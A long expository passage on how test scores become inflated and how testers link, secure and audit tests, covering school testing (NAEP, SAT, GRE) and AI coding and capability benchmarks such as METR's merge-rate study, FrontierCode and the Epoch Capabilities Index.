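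Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

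Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. But even allowing for these details, the gap is too large to take a 60% score to mean that the model can resolve 60% of real issues.

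The study also found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly by writing cleaner code, which earns no credit on a test that checks only whether the code works. A benchmark can therefore miss real gains near its ceiling while rewarding false ones. METR found weaker evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time, so it may not be real.

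### FrontierCode and a different definition of success

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around maintainers' decisions about whether to merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also listed the faults that would stop them merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted checklist that also covers things like style and readability.

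In one task, a model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so the patch would have passed the kind of test SWE-bench uses. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, and the maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the patch.

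FrontierCode also tries to avoid rejecting good work. If a patch uses a function name the tests don't expect, a language model adapts the tests. Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. The company also sells a product in the market that its benchmark ranks. Whether a patch is mergeable is partly a matter of taste, as METR's 68% suggests. A written checklist holds every model to the same standard, but another maintainer might have written a different one.

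The second version came out in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks come from 55% more projects, and the human solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1. The second version also emphasizes thoroughness more. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, a model should find and fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
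|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them much better. It also changed their order. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth, which suggests that the company didn't design the revision to favor it. The two versions differ in the size of the tasks, the choice of projects and the standard for accepting a patch, so we can't tell from the scores which of these caused SWE-2's fall. Quoting both scores as "FrontierCode" would also give the false impression that Claude Opus 5.5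 got 9 points worse at programming.

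## Keeping scores comparable when the questions change

New questions make a test harder to prepare for, but they can also make progress impossible to track, because a lower average may mean only that the new questions are harder. To compare scores from different years, someone has to put them on one scale, which testing experts call linking.

To link two tests, either the same test takers must take both or the tests must share some questions. Readers know that FrontierCode 2.0 is harder than version 1.1 because the same eight models took both. Pupils learn too much between one year's test and the next for schools to compare the tests this way, so testing programmes usually repeat some questions, called anchor items.

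Equating is the strictest kind of linking. It applies only to test forms built to the same specifications, and once the scores are equated, a student should have no reason to prefer one form to another. The College Board equates the SAT forms it gives in March and May. Colleges also use tables that match SAT scores with ACT scores, but that link is looser because the two tests don't cover quite the same material.

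### The Rasch model

The simplest model for this work is the formula used earlier to show how items drift. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960. It gives the chance of a correct answer as $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, where $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

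The model's predictions depend only on the gap between a pupil's ability and an item's difficulty. If a programme added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the model would predict the same answers. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and many programmes set it at the average ability of the pupils who took the test that year. If the next year's pupils are better, the zero point moves up, and the same anchor items seem to get easier.

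The table below shows how three anchor items can correct for this. The old scale is based on last year's pupils, and the new one on this year's.

| | Old difficulty | New estimate | New estimate if item 3 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor item 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Anchor item 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Anchor item 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Amount to add to new scores | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
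| Old-scale value of a new ability of 1.2 | | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Without a leak, all three items look half a unit easier, so the programme concludes that this year's average pupil is half a unit better than last year's. It adds 0.5 to every new score, so a pupil with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale gets 1.7 on the old one.

If the third item leaks, many pupils answer it from memory and its estimated difficulty falls to −1.0. The programme then adds 1.0 to every score, including those of pupils who never saw the leaked item. The pupil who should get 1.7 gets 2.2, and the year's improvement looks twice as large as it was.

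### Screening the anchors

Using more anchors limits the damage. With 30 anchors, the same leak would raise the average shift by only 0.05. Programmes also check how far each anchor has moved. A common rule for tests based on the Rasch model is to flag any anchor whose shift differs from the typical one by more than about 0.3. In the example, the shifts are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, so this rule would flag the third anchor.

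The rule works badly if "typical" means the average, because a leaked item pulls the average towards itself. The average shift here is 1.0, and all three anchors are more than 0.3 away from it. The median is 0.5, and only the leaked item is far from it. Once the programme drops that item as an anchor, the other two give the right shift. Statisticians often repeat the process several times, because one very bad anchor can hide others.

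Newer methods also account for uncertainty in the link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes one for tests whose questions keep changing. The method discards anchors whose estimated difficulty hasn't settled and gives more weight to those that more people have answered. It also recalculates the link for many plausible sets of difficulties, so the final scores reflect uncertainty about the anchors.

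Statistics can't show why an anchor question became easier. It may have leaked, or schools may have started teaching the topic well, which is one cause of item parameter drift. Dropping the question removes a false gain if it leaked, but part of a real gain if teaching improved, so someone has to look at the question and find out what happened.

Screening also fails when all the anchors are distorted by a similar amount. If all three anchors had leaked and each seemed 1.5 units easier as a result, every shift would be 2.0, none would stand out, and the pupil would get 3.2. Coaching can have a similar effect without any leak. When teachers drill the kinds of question that come up every year, the anchors and the new questions both become easier, and the programme records the change as growth. Equating can therefore work as intended on a test with badly inflated scores, and it takes an outside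 audit to find the inflation.

### NAEP's puzzling reading scores

An anchor item can also fail because the rest of the test changes. NAEP, the national test that researchers use to check state results, had this problem in 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the results suggested a substantial fall in reading since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18 years. Officials delayed publication by at least four months to investigate.

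NAEP had kept many of its old reading questions but changed much of the test around them. In *The 1986 NAEP Design*, Messick (1985) listed several planned changes, including a new definition of age eligibility, a single spring testing period for all three age groups, and an assessment covering four subjects. In 1984 the reading questions had shared booklets with writing tasks. In 1986 they appeared alongside maths and science questions, in a different order and with different time limits. A question can become harder when it comes later in a booklet or when pupils have to hurry. But the scaling treated the repeated questions as equally hard in both years, so any extra difficulty appeared as a decline in reading.

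Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of experts blamed the declines in NAEP scores on the changes in the test's design and administration. Most members suspected the changes had mainly hurt poorer students. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard education professor on the panel, disagreed and argued that the declines were real.

NAEP tested the panel's explanation in 1988 by giving the 1984 version to one random sample of pupils and the 1986 version to another. The two groups should have been equally good readers, so any difference on the same questions had to come from the booklets and procedures. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) attributed much of the drop to these changes. Some of the decline could still have been real, but nobody could have measured it by comparing the published scores.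 Albert Beaton concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and testing experts still repeat his advice.

NAEP adopted this rule for its long-term trend assessment, which it runs separately from its main assessment. The trend assessment kept nearly the same booklets and procedures for many years, while the main assessment changes with what schools teach. When NAEP modernised the trend assessment in 2004, it gave the old and new versions to random samples of pupils in the same year to measure the effect of the switch.

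A fixed test becomes dated, though, and the two assessments can give different results. During the 1990s, fourth-graders' maths scores rose much more on the main assessment than nine-year-olds' scores did on the trend assessment. Both results may have been right, because the main assessment gave more weight to topics that schools had recently started to emphasise. Anyone measuring progress in maths still has to decide how much weight to give each topic.

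### The SAT's new scale

Scores can also jump when the questions and conditions stay the same but the test's owner changes the scoring scale. In 1941 the College Board set the average SAT score for that April's test takers at 500 and linked later forms to that scale. By the early 1990s the averages had drifted to about 425 in the verbal section and 475 in maths, partly because a much broader group of pupils was taking the test. A pupil who scored 450 in both sections was above average in verbal and below average in maths.

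In April 1995 the College Board recentred the SAT scale so that 500 was again about average in both sections. A verbal score of 500 became 580, and a maths score of 500 became 520. Recentring didn't change any questions, though the Board had revised the test a year earlier. The reported average verbal score rose from 428 for the class of 1995 to 505 for the class of 1996. On the new scale, the class of 1995 averaged 504, so the real increase was one point.

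The Board published conversion tables, so anyone could still follow the decades of decline that critics accused it of hiding. The permanent loss was at the top of the scale, where every verbal score from 730 up became 800. A college could no longer distinguish a pupil who would have scored 740 on the old scale from one who would have scored 800.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI benchmarks seldom share questions, but many models are tested on more than one benchmark, so researchers can link benchmarks through the models they have in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Those scores covered fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers were from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind funded the work.

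Their formula resembles the Rasch model but treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. The model's capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 3 units above the old one's. It should therefore score about 95% on the old benchmark. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

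AI models are well suited to this kind of link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people. A released model also learns nothing between tests, so researchers can give it next year's benchmark too, as long as its developer still offers it. But the testing conditions have to stay the same, as NAEP found. Some of the scores Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources that ran different models through different harnesses.

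Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The page also compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult on the ECI scale. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates models of similar ability better, but over a narrower range.

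The zero and the unit of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. It recalculates the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change slightly even if its own data haven't changed. Epoch also says it may revisit the two fixed points, which would be like recentring the SAT. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give its date.

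The index is informative about models' abilities. Ho and colleagues compared an early version with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The linked capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

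A long series also shows trends that no single benchmark could. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for other models was 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November).

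### Whether ten points is always ten points

Epoch says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the size of each step comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ.

The objection is mathematically sound. Replace every capability and difficulty with its exponential, so that $c=e^{C}$ and $d=e^{D}$. The formula becomes

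$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}},$$

which predicts exactly the same scores. On this scale, steady progress in ECI points looks like exponential growth. The benchmark data can't show which scale is the right one. They can show that one model ranks above another, because the ranking is the same on both scales.

A claim that progress has sped up therefore needs further support. Ho and colleagues found that the rate nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. But their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. METR's time horizons also grew faster from about the same time, which lends the finding some support, but according to the essay, both measures could share the same flaw.

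### Models with different strengths

The ECI summarises each model with a single ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this is more plausible for language models than for people, because developers first train nearly all models to predict internet text. The ECI formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. But Kearns found that such abilities largely reflect model size, which is a reason for caution. He proposes estimating size and abilities separately, and his version better predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out.

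The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham at Epoch had earlier found that a second factor explained much of the remaining variation in scores. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

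Differences in what models are good at can distort the links between benchmarks. Suppose the only models that have taken both an old maths benchmark and a new coding benchmark are unusually good at coding. Their high coding scores make the new benchmark look easier than it is. If an all-round model then takes only the coding benchmark, the index will underrate it.

One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model and let each item depend on them to different degrees. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) sets out this multidimensional version of item response theory. Epoch has a simpler approach, which is to publish separate indexes for some subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall but 170 in maths, a record at the time.

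A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The LessWrong post *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* therefore uses four abilities to analyze people and models together.

### Items that are easier for some models

Linking also assumes that an item is equally hard for any two models of equal ability. Contamination breaks this assumption, just as a leaked anchor does. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested how much contamination matters on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU by comparing each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to paraphrases. A model that had memorised a question should do better on the original wording.

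The researchers first checked the method on models that others had contaminated on purpose. Training on the test questions gave a model an average advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording, while training on legitimate practice questions gave it none. They then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and on the paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation where half the models were contaminated, the ranking didn't change much until those models had an advantage of about 16 points. Among the public models, the advantage was below 3.5 points in 95% of cases.

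This is good evidence that contamination hardly affected the order of these models, but weaker evidence that it inflates scores, which is the first half of the paper's title. Paraphrasing made some questions harder for every model, so Xiao and Cheng measured each advantage relative to a base version of Llama 2 that they assumed was uncontaminated. The median advantage was zero. If Llama 2 and the other models had all memorised the same questions, subtracting Llama 2's result would have hidden the inflation, just as screening misses anchor questions that all leak together.

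A school can compare this year's pupils with those who took the test before the leak, but AI researchers often have no such group. Xiao and Cheng examined one set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks in which nine of the benchmarks came out before any model's training data ended, so any of the models could have been trained on them. The 47 public models also date from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and developers may prepare today's models less evenly.

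Questions can favour some models for reasons other than memorisation. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that were easier for some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, than for models of similar ability from other families. They removed the half of each benchmark's questions with the largest differences, kept the balance of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

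The overall rankings changed little. But among models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% of pairs swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. Removing the same number of items at random reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs. No family consistently gained from the change, so the benchmarks don't seem to favour one developer. However, a lead of less than a point over another company's model may depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

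### Too few test takers

Finding a bad anchor requires a good estimate of its difficulty, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a few dozen or a few hundred models give much rougher estimates than large human samples. In the best case, the standard error of an item's difficulty in the Rasch model is about $2/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ test takers. With 5,000 pupils it is 0.03 units, and with 50 models it is 0.28. School testing programs commonly flag anchors whose difficulty moves by more than 0.3 units, but with 50 models this rule would flag many sound items by chance. Similarities within model families make the estimates even rougher.

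The paper's remedy is to use more of the information in each answer. For some models, evaluators can see how much probability the model gave the correct option. A model that gave it 90% and one that gave it 40% might both have picked it, and right-or-wrong scoring would give them the same mark. But many evaluations of commercial models record only the final answer.

The links are weakest for the newest models and benchmarks. When a very hard benchmark comes out, most models score near zero, which shows that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. A nearly saturated benchmark also measures models less precisely. In a simplified calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* places a model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath at about 162 on the ECI, give or take 0.75 points, and a model that scores 95% at 176,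 give or take 4.

The same model can get different scores when two organisations link different sets of benchmarks. The index that Kaplan proposed for tracking AI progress is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes many internal benchmarks. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data for the two versions to be directly comparable. OpenAI's o1 scores about the same on both, with 142.5 on Anthropic's version and 142.7 on Epoch's. But o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147.1 on Epoch's, so the improvement from o1 to o3 is nearly 50% larger on Anthropic's scale. If developers agreed on a limit of 148, o3 would exceed it on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch's.

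## Replacing, hiding and auditing questions

Linking lets a testing programme change its questions and still compare scores across years. Whether new questions make scores more trustworthy depends on what inflated the old scores. Some pupils and models have already been exposed to the particular questions, while others have been trained on the format or mainly on the topics that come up most often. Testers can replace the questions, keep them secret, or add unfamiliar ones and check whether scores are lower on those.

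### New questions in schools

Many school tests use a new form every year, so memorising last year's answers doesn't help. Each new question commonly costs more than $1,000, because specialists write it, reviewers check it for errors and bias, and pupils try it out. Programmes sometimes reuse old questions instead, as New York did in 2021 during the pandemic, according to Chalkbeat's *NY recycles state test questions*.

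New questions do little against coaching if they resemble the old ones, as the audits in Texas and the unnamed district found. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, attribute this to patterns that recur from one version of a test to the next, sometimes in near-copies of old questions. Some of this copying is deliberate. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study, has developed templates that produce many close variants of a question, all meant to be equally hard.

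Small details in test questions can be as predictable as topics. A test writer may always draw straight-line graphs that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero. Pupils who have practised only with such graphs can answer every new question without understanding a line that slopes downwards. Koretz and Béguin cite ETS research on GRE maths questions, in which candidates generally found close variants easier than questions that tested the same mathematics in a different style.

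Koretz later pointed out that a test needs some incidental details of this kind, but they often don't have to be the same every year. Varying them would make the difficulty of new questions less consistent and comparisons of scores between years less exact.

### Refreshed AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks need new questions even more than school tests do, because a question on the internet can enter the training data of every later model. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks with a continuing supply of new questions.

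| Benchmark | Source of new questions | Schedule or use of dates |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Recent contests, research papers and news | Planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest websites | Dates each problem, so testers can count only those newer than a model's training data |
| SWE-rebench | Recent issues on GitHub | Adds new tasks about once a month |
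| ForecastBench | Events that haven't happened yet | Starts a new round every two weeks |

Naman Jain and colleagues, who released LiveCodeBench in 2024, used the dates of its problems to detect probable contamination. They found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. Its results on problems from other websites changed much less. The model had most likely trained on the older LeetCode problems.

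A benchmark that announces a schedule for replacing its questions may not keep to it. LiveBench released four versions between June and November 2024, but not another until April 2025. It withheld the newest questions for a while after each update, which gave some protection during the gap. LiveCodeBench's sixth release contained 1,055 problems from contests up to April 2025, so the training data of any later model could have included all of them.

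The cloud computing company Nebius uses software to turn recent GitHub issues into coding tasks for its SWE-rebench benchmark. By late 2025, a monthly batch contained about 50 tasks. A model that solves half of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so one month's results can't reliably rank closely matched models. Nebius runs each model several times, which reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts but not the effect of which tasks happen to be in the batch.

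Refreshing a benchmark protects well against memorised answers, but poorly against practice with the type of task. Nebius used its software to build a public collection of more than 21,000 tasks for training coding agents. A developer who trains a model on them breaks no rule and sees none of next month's tasks, but the model gets practice with the same format, similar projects and the same kind of grading. Some of that practice will improve the model's programming in general, but its score on next month's tasks can't show how much.

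ForecastBench has the strongest protection against leaks because its questions are about future events, so the answers don't exist yet. But testers have to wait for the events before they can score the forecasts, and few of the abilities people want to measure can be tested this way.

### How Kaplan copied the GRE

Testers can save money by keeping questions secret and reusing them. Computer-adaptive tests depend on this. The computer chooses each question from a stock called an item pool, based on the candidate's earlier answers. Different candidates take the test on many days of the year.

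ETS introduced an adaptive GRE in 1993. In autumn 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take it and memorise the questions. They reconstructed a large part of the question pool, and in December Kaplan gave the questions to ETS as evidence that the test was insecure. ETS briefly suspended computer testing, then offered the test on fewer days. It also sued Kaplan, and the two later settled.

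Simple arithmetic explains why so few people were enough. If each candidate sees a random share $s$ of the pool, then $k$ candidates together see about

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

of it. With a share of 10% each, 20 candidates would see 88%. An adaptive test doesn't choose at random, though. It favours the questions that measure most precisely, so a group like Kaplan's would see fewer different questions, but those are the ones that later candidates are most likely to get.

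### Limits on how often a question appears

Test makers responded to this problem by limiting each question's exposure. In 1985 J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter, who worked on adaptive testing for the US Navy, had proposed a rule that became a standard method. Let $P(S_i)$ be the probability that the computer selects question $i$ for a candidate, and $K_i$ the probability that it then shows the question instead of moving on to another. The share of candidates who see the question is

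$$P(A_i)=K_i\,P(S_i).$$

To keep that share at or below a limit $r$, the test makers set

$$K_i=\min\left(1,\frac{r}{P(S_i)}\right).$$

Suppose the limit is 20% and the computer would select a question for half of all candidates. Then $K_i$ is 0.4, so 20% of candidates see the question. Holding it back makes the computer choose other questions more often, so test makers simulate many candidates and adjust the $K_i$ values until every question stays within the limit.

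The rule makes scores slightly less precise, because candidates sometimes get the second-best question. It also needs a large pool. If a test draws 30 questions from a pool of 300, the average question appears for 10% of candidates, so no rule can keep every question below that rate. Even with a limit across all candidates, those of similar ability may see many of the same questions. If a very hard question comes up only for the strongest fifth of candidates, a 20% limit would allow all of them to see it.

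Exposure limits for AI benchmarks would have to count developers rather than models, because a question that reaches a developer once can enter the training data of every model the developer builds afterwards. When Scale AI launched private leaderboards in 2024, it said it would list a model only if the model's developer was encountering the questions for the first time. This rule protects the questions, but it also means that the same questions can't be used to track a developer's progress.

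### New York's disclosure law

Secrecy can also hide bad questions. In 1979 New York passed a "truth in testing" law, which let people who took college and graduate admissions tests obtain the questions, the official answers and their own answers. Supporters argued that people whose futures depended on a test should be able to check it. Daniel Lowen, for example, could challenge the PSAT's faulty pyramid question only once he knew the official answer.

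Testers can't safely reuse a form after publishing it, so companies had to write more forms under New York's law, and they cut the number of test dates in the state. The Association of American Medical Colleges went to court over its medical school admissions test, the MCAT, and in 1980 a federal judge blocked New York from applying the law to the MCAT.

Publishing test questions has mixed effects on coaching. It makes patterns easier to find, as it did with New York's school tests. But coaching companies can collect questions anyway, and publication at least gives pupils who can't afford a course the same information.

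Owners of AI benchmarks face a similar choice between keeping questions secret and letting outsiders check them. Outsiders found many of the errors in MMLU and SWE-bench because they could read the questions. They can't check FrontierCode this way because Cognition keeps its tasks private. An owner can do some of both by keeping questions secret while they are in use and publishing them afterwards, but by then a faulty question may have affected years of scores.

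### Giving each pupil part of the test

NAEP uses matrix sampling, in which each pupil answers only a small part of the question pool. If the pool has ten blocks of questions and each pupil takes two, test makers need 45 booklets to pair every block with every other. Each pupil sees a fifth of the questions, but the national results cover all of them.

Besides protecting against leaks, matrix sampling lets a test cover much more of the subject, because no pupil has to answer every question. Teachers therefore gain less by dropping some topics to concentrate on others. But scores from different booklets aren't directly comparable, and two blocks of questions give little information about one pupil. This doesn't matter for NAEP, which doesn't report individual scores, but a state that uses its test to decide who graduates needs them.

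An AI model can easily answer the whole pool, so the main reason to give each model only some of the questions would be to stop any one developer from seeing them all. If two models each answered a different random 500 questions from a pool of 5,000, the standard error of the gap between their scores could be about 3 points. That would be precise enough to track broad progress, but not to choose between the two best models.

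### Hidden questions for AI models

Some benchmark makers label their files with a canary string, a unique random code. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any documents that contain it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on something that contained it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, helped to popularise this method.

A canary works only if people who copy the questions also copy the code, and developers look for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. A model can reproduce a canary without having been trained on the questions, since people also quote the codes when discussing contamination.

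A held-out set, which the benchmark's owner never publishes, gives better protection. But the evaluator still has to give the model the questions, which means sending them to the developer if the model runs only on the developer's computers. The evaluator can keep the answers private, but the developer could hire experts to work them out. A promise to delete the questions is hard to verify, and developers rarely allow outsiders to run their most valuable models on other computers.

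Scores can reveal information about the answers even if nobody sees the questions. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack on a hidden set of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%, and combines the sets by taking the most common answer to each question. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the combined answers should score about 60%.

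Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the benchmark's owner publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score again. Serious developers don't submit random answers, but a developer who repeatedly tests new versions and keeps the best is using the same information from the scores. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this inflation unless the owner also limits how often developers can see their scores.

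In 2026 researchers proposed releasing item-level data, which would show how each model did on each question. Outsiders could then look for faulty questions, unusual patterns and questions that favour certain models.

To keep the questions secret, an owner might release only the marks, with a code number for each question. But a developer that has logged the questions and its model's answers would learn from the marks which answers were right, and could train its model on the right ones. It would be safer to release the marks once a question is no longer in use, or to give researchers earlier access under supervision.

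### Audit questions inside the test

New questions and secrecy both leave coaching largely undetected. A separate audit test can detect it, but Koretz and Béguin note that a suitable one is often unavailable. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Koretz and Béguin propose building the audit into the high-stakes test, a design they call a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions follow the usual patterns, and a few audit questions deliberately break them. A large gap between a pupil's results on the two kinds may indicate score inflation.

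Some audit questions cover parts of the subject that the test normally leaves out, while others test familiar content in an unfamiliar way. For example, *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) suggests letting pupils use a calculator on a triangle without a whole-number answer, to catch those who have only memorised the common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras' theorem.

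Testers first have to decide what the score should mean. After No Child Left Behind became law, a panel considered how to use NAEP to check state results. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests differed in format and other ways. Koretz and Béguin object that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know. If pupils can use a skill only in the state test's format, that is a reason to doubt their state score.

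An audit question may also be harder for reasons unrelated to coaching. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this problem differently.

| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit questions from the first year | Testers can compare difficulty before teachers have adapted to the test | Designers must guess which patterns teachers will exploit |
| Rotating audit questions, compared in the first year | Teachers find it harder to prepare for them | Designers need many varied questions and still have to guess |
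| Audit questions added later | Designers can study old forms and coaching books | Testers don't know how the difficulty compared before coaching began |
| Some from the first year and others later | The early questions can help put the later ones on the original scale | The test needs room for both |
| Audit questions added later and also given to pupils elsewhere | Pupils who haven't prepared for the test show how hard the questions are | Pupils elsewhere may follow a different curriculum or not try hard |

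Adding audit questions later can still reveal which schools have more score inflation, but it may greatly underestimate the total inflation. Linking the audit questions through ordinary anchor questions doesn't solve this problem, because coaching on the anchor questions would make the audit questions look harder than they are.

### Three pilots in New York

New York let Koretz and colleagues try the method on its maths tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. They wanted to see whether audit questions could detect score inflation that people already knew was severe. The state's average on its eighth-grade maths test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as its NAEP average had over a four-year period that included those years.

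| Pilot | Setting | Audit questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate test for trying out new questions | Six per form | Small samples of pupils, with little reason to try |
| B | The official state test | At most four per form | Too few questions to measure each pupil well |
| C | The official state test, after the state broadened it | Questions on standards the state hadn't tested before | The state's contractor chose the questions |

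In pilots A and B, most audit questions came from NAEP, the international study TIMSS, and tests in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. The researchers adapted many of them to New York's four-choice format. They kept other differences between the audit questions and the usual ones small, so that lower scores on a harder question wouldn't look like evidence of coaching.

They had no results from before teachers adapted to the test, so a simple gap could mean either inflation or harder questions. Let $R$ be the share of ordinary questions that a group answers correctly, $A$ the share of audit questions, $I$ the inflation on the ordinary questions, and $d$ the part of the gap that comes from other differences, such as difficulty. On average,

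$$R-A=I+d.$$

If $d$ is the same for two groups, subtracting one group's gap from the other's removes it:

$$(R_1-A_1)-(R_2-A_2)=I_1-I_2.$$

The most important comparison involved pupils who had scored up to three points below the state's proficiency mark the year before. These pupils are the usual targets of triage, and earlier research had found that they made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. If the audit worked, they should have had a larger gap than other pupils.

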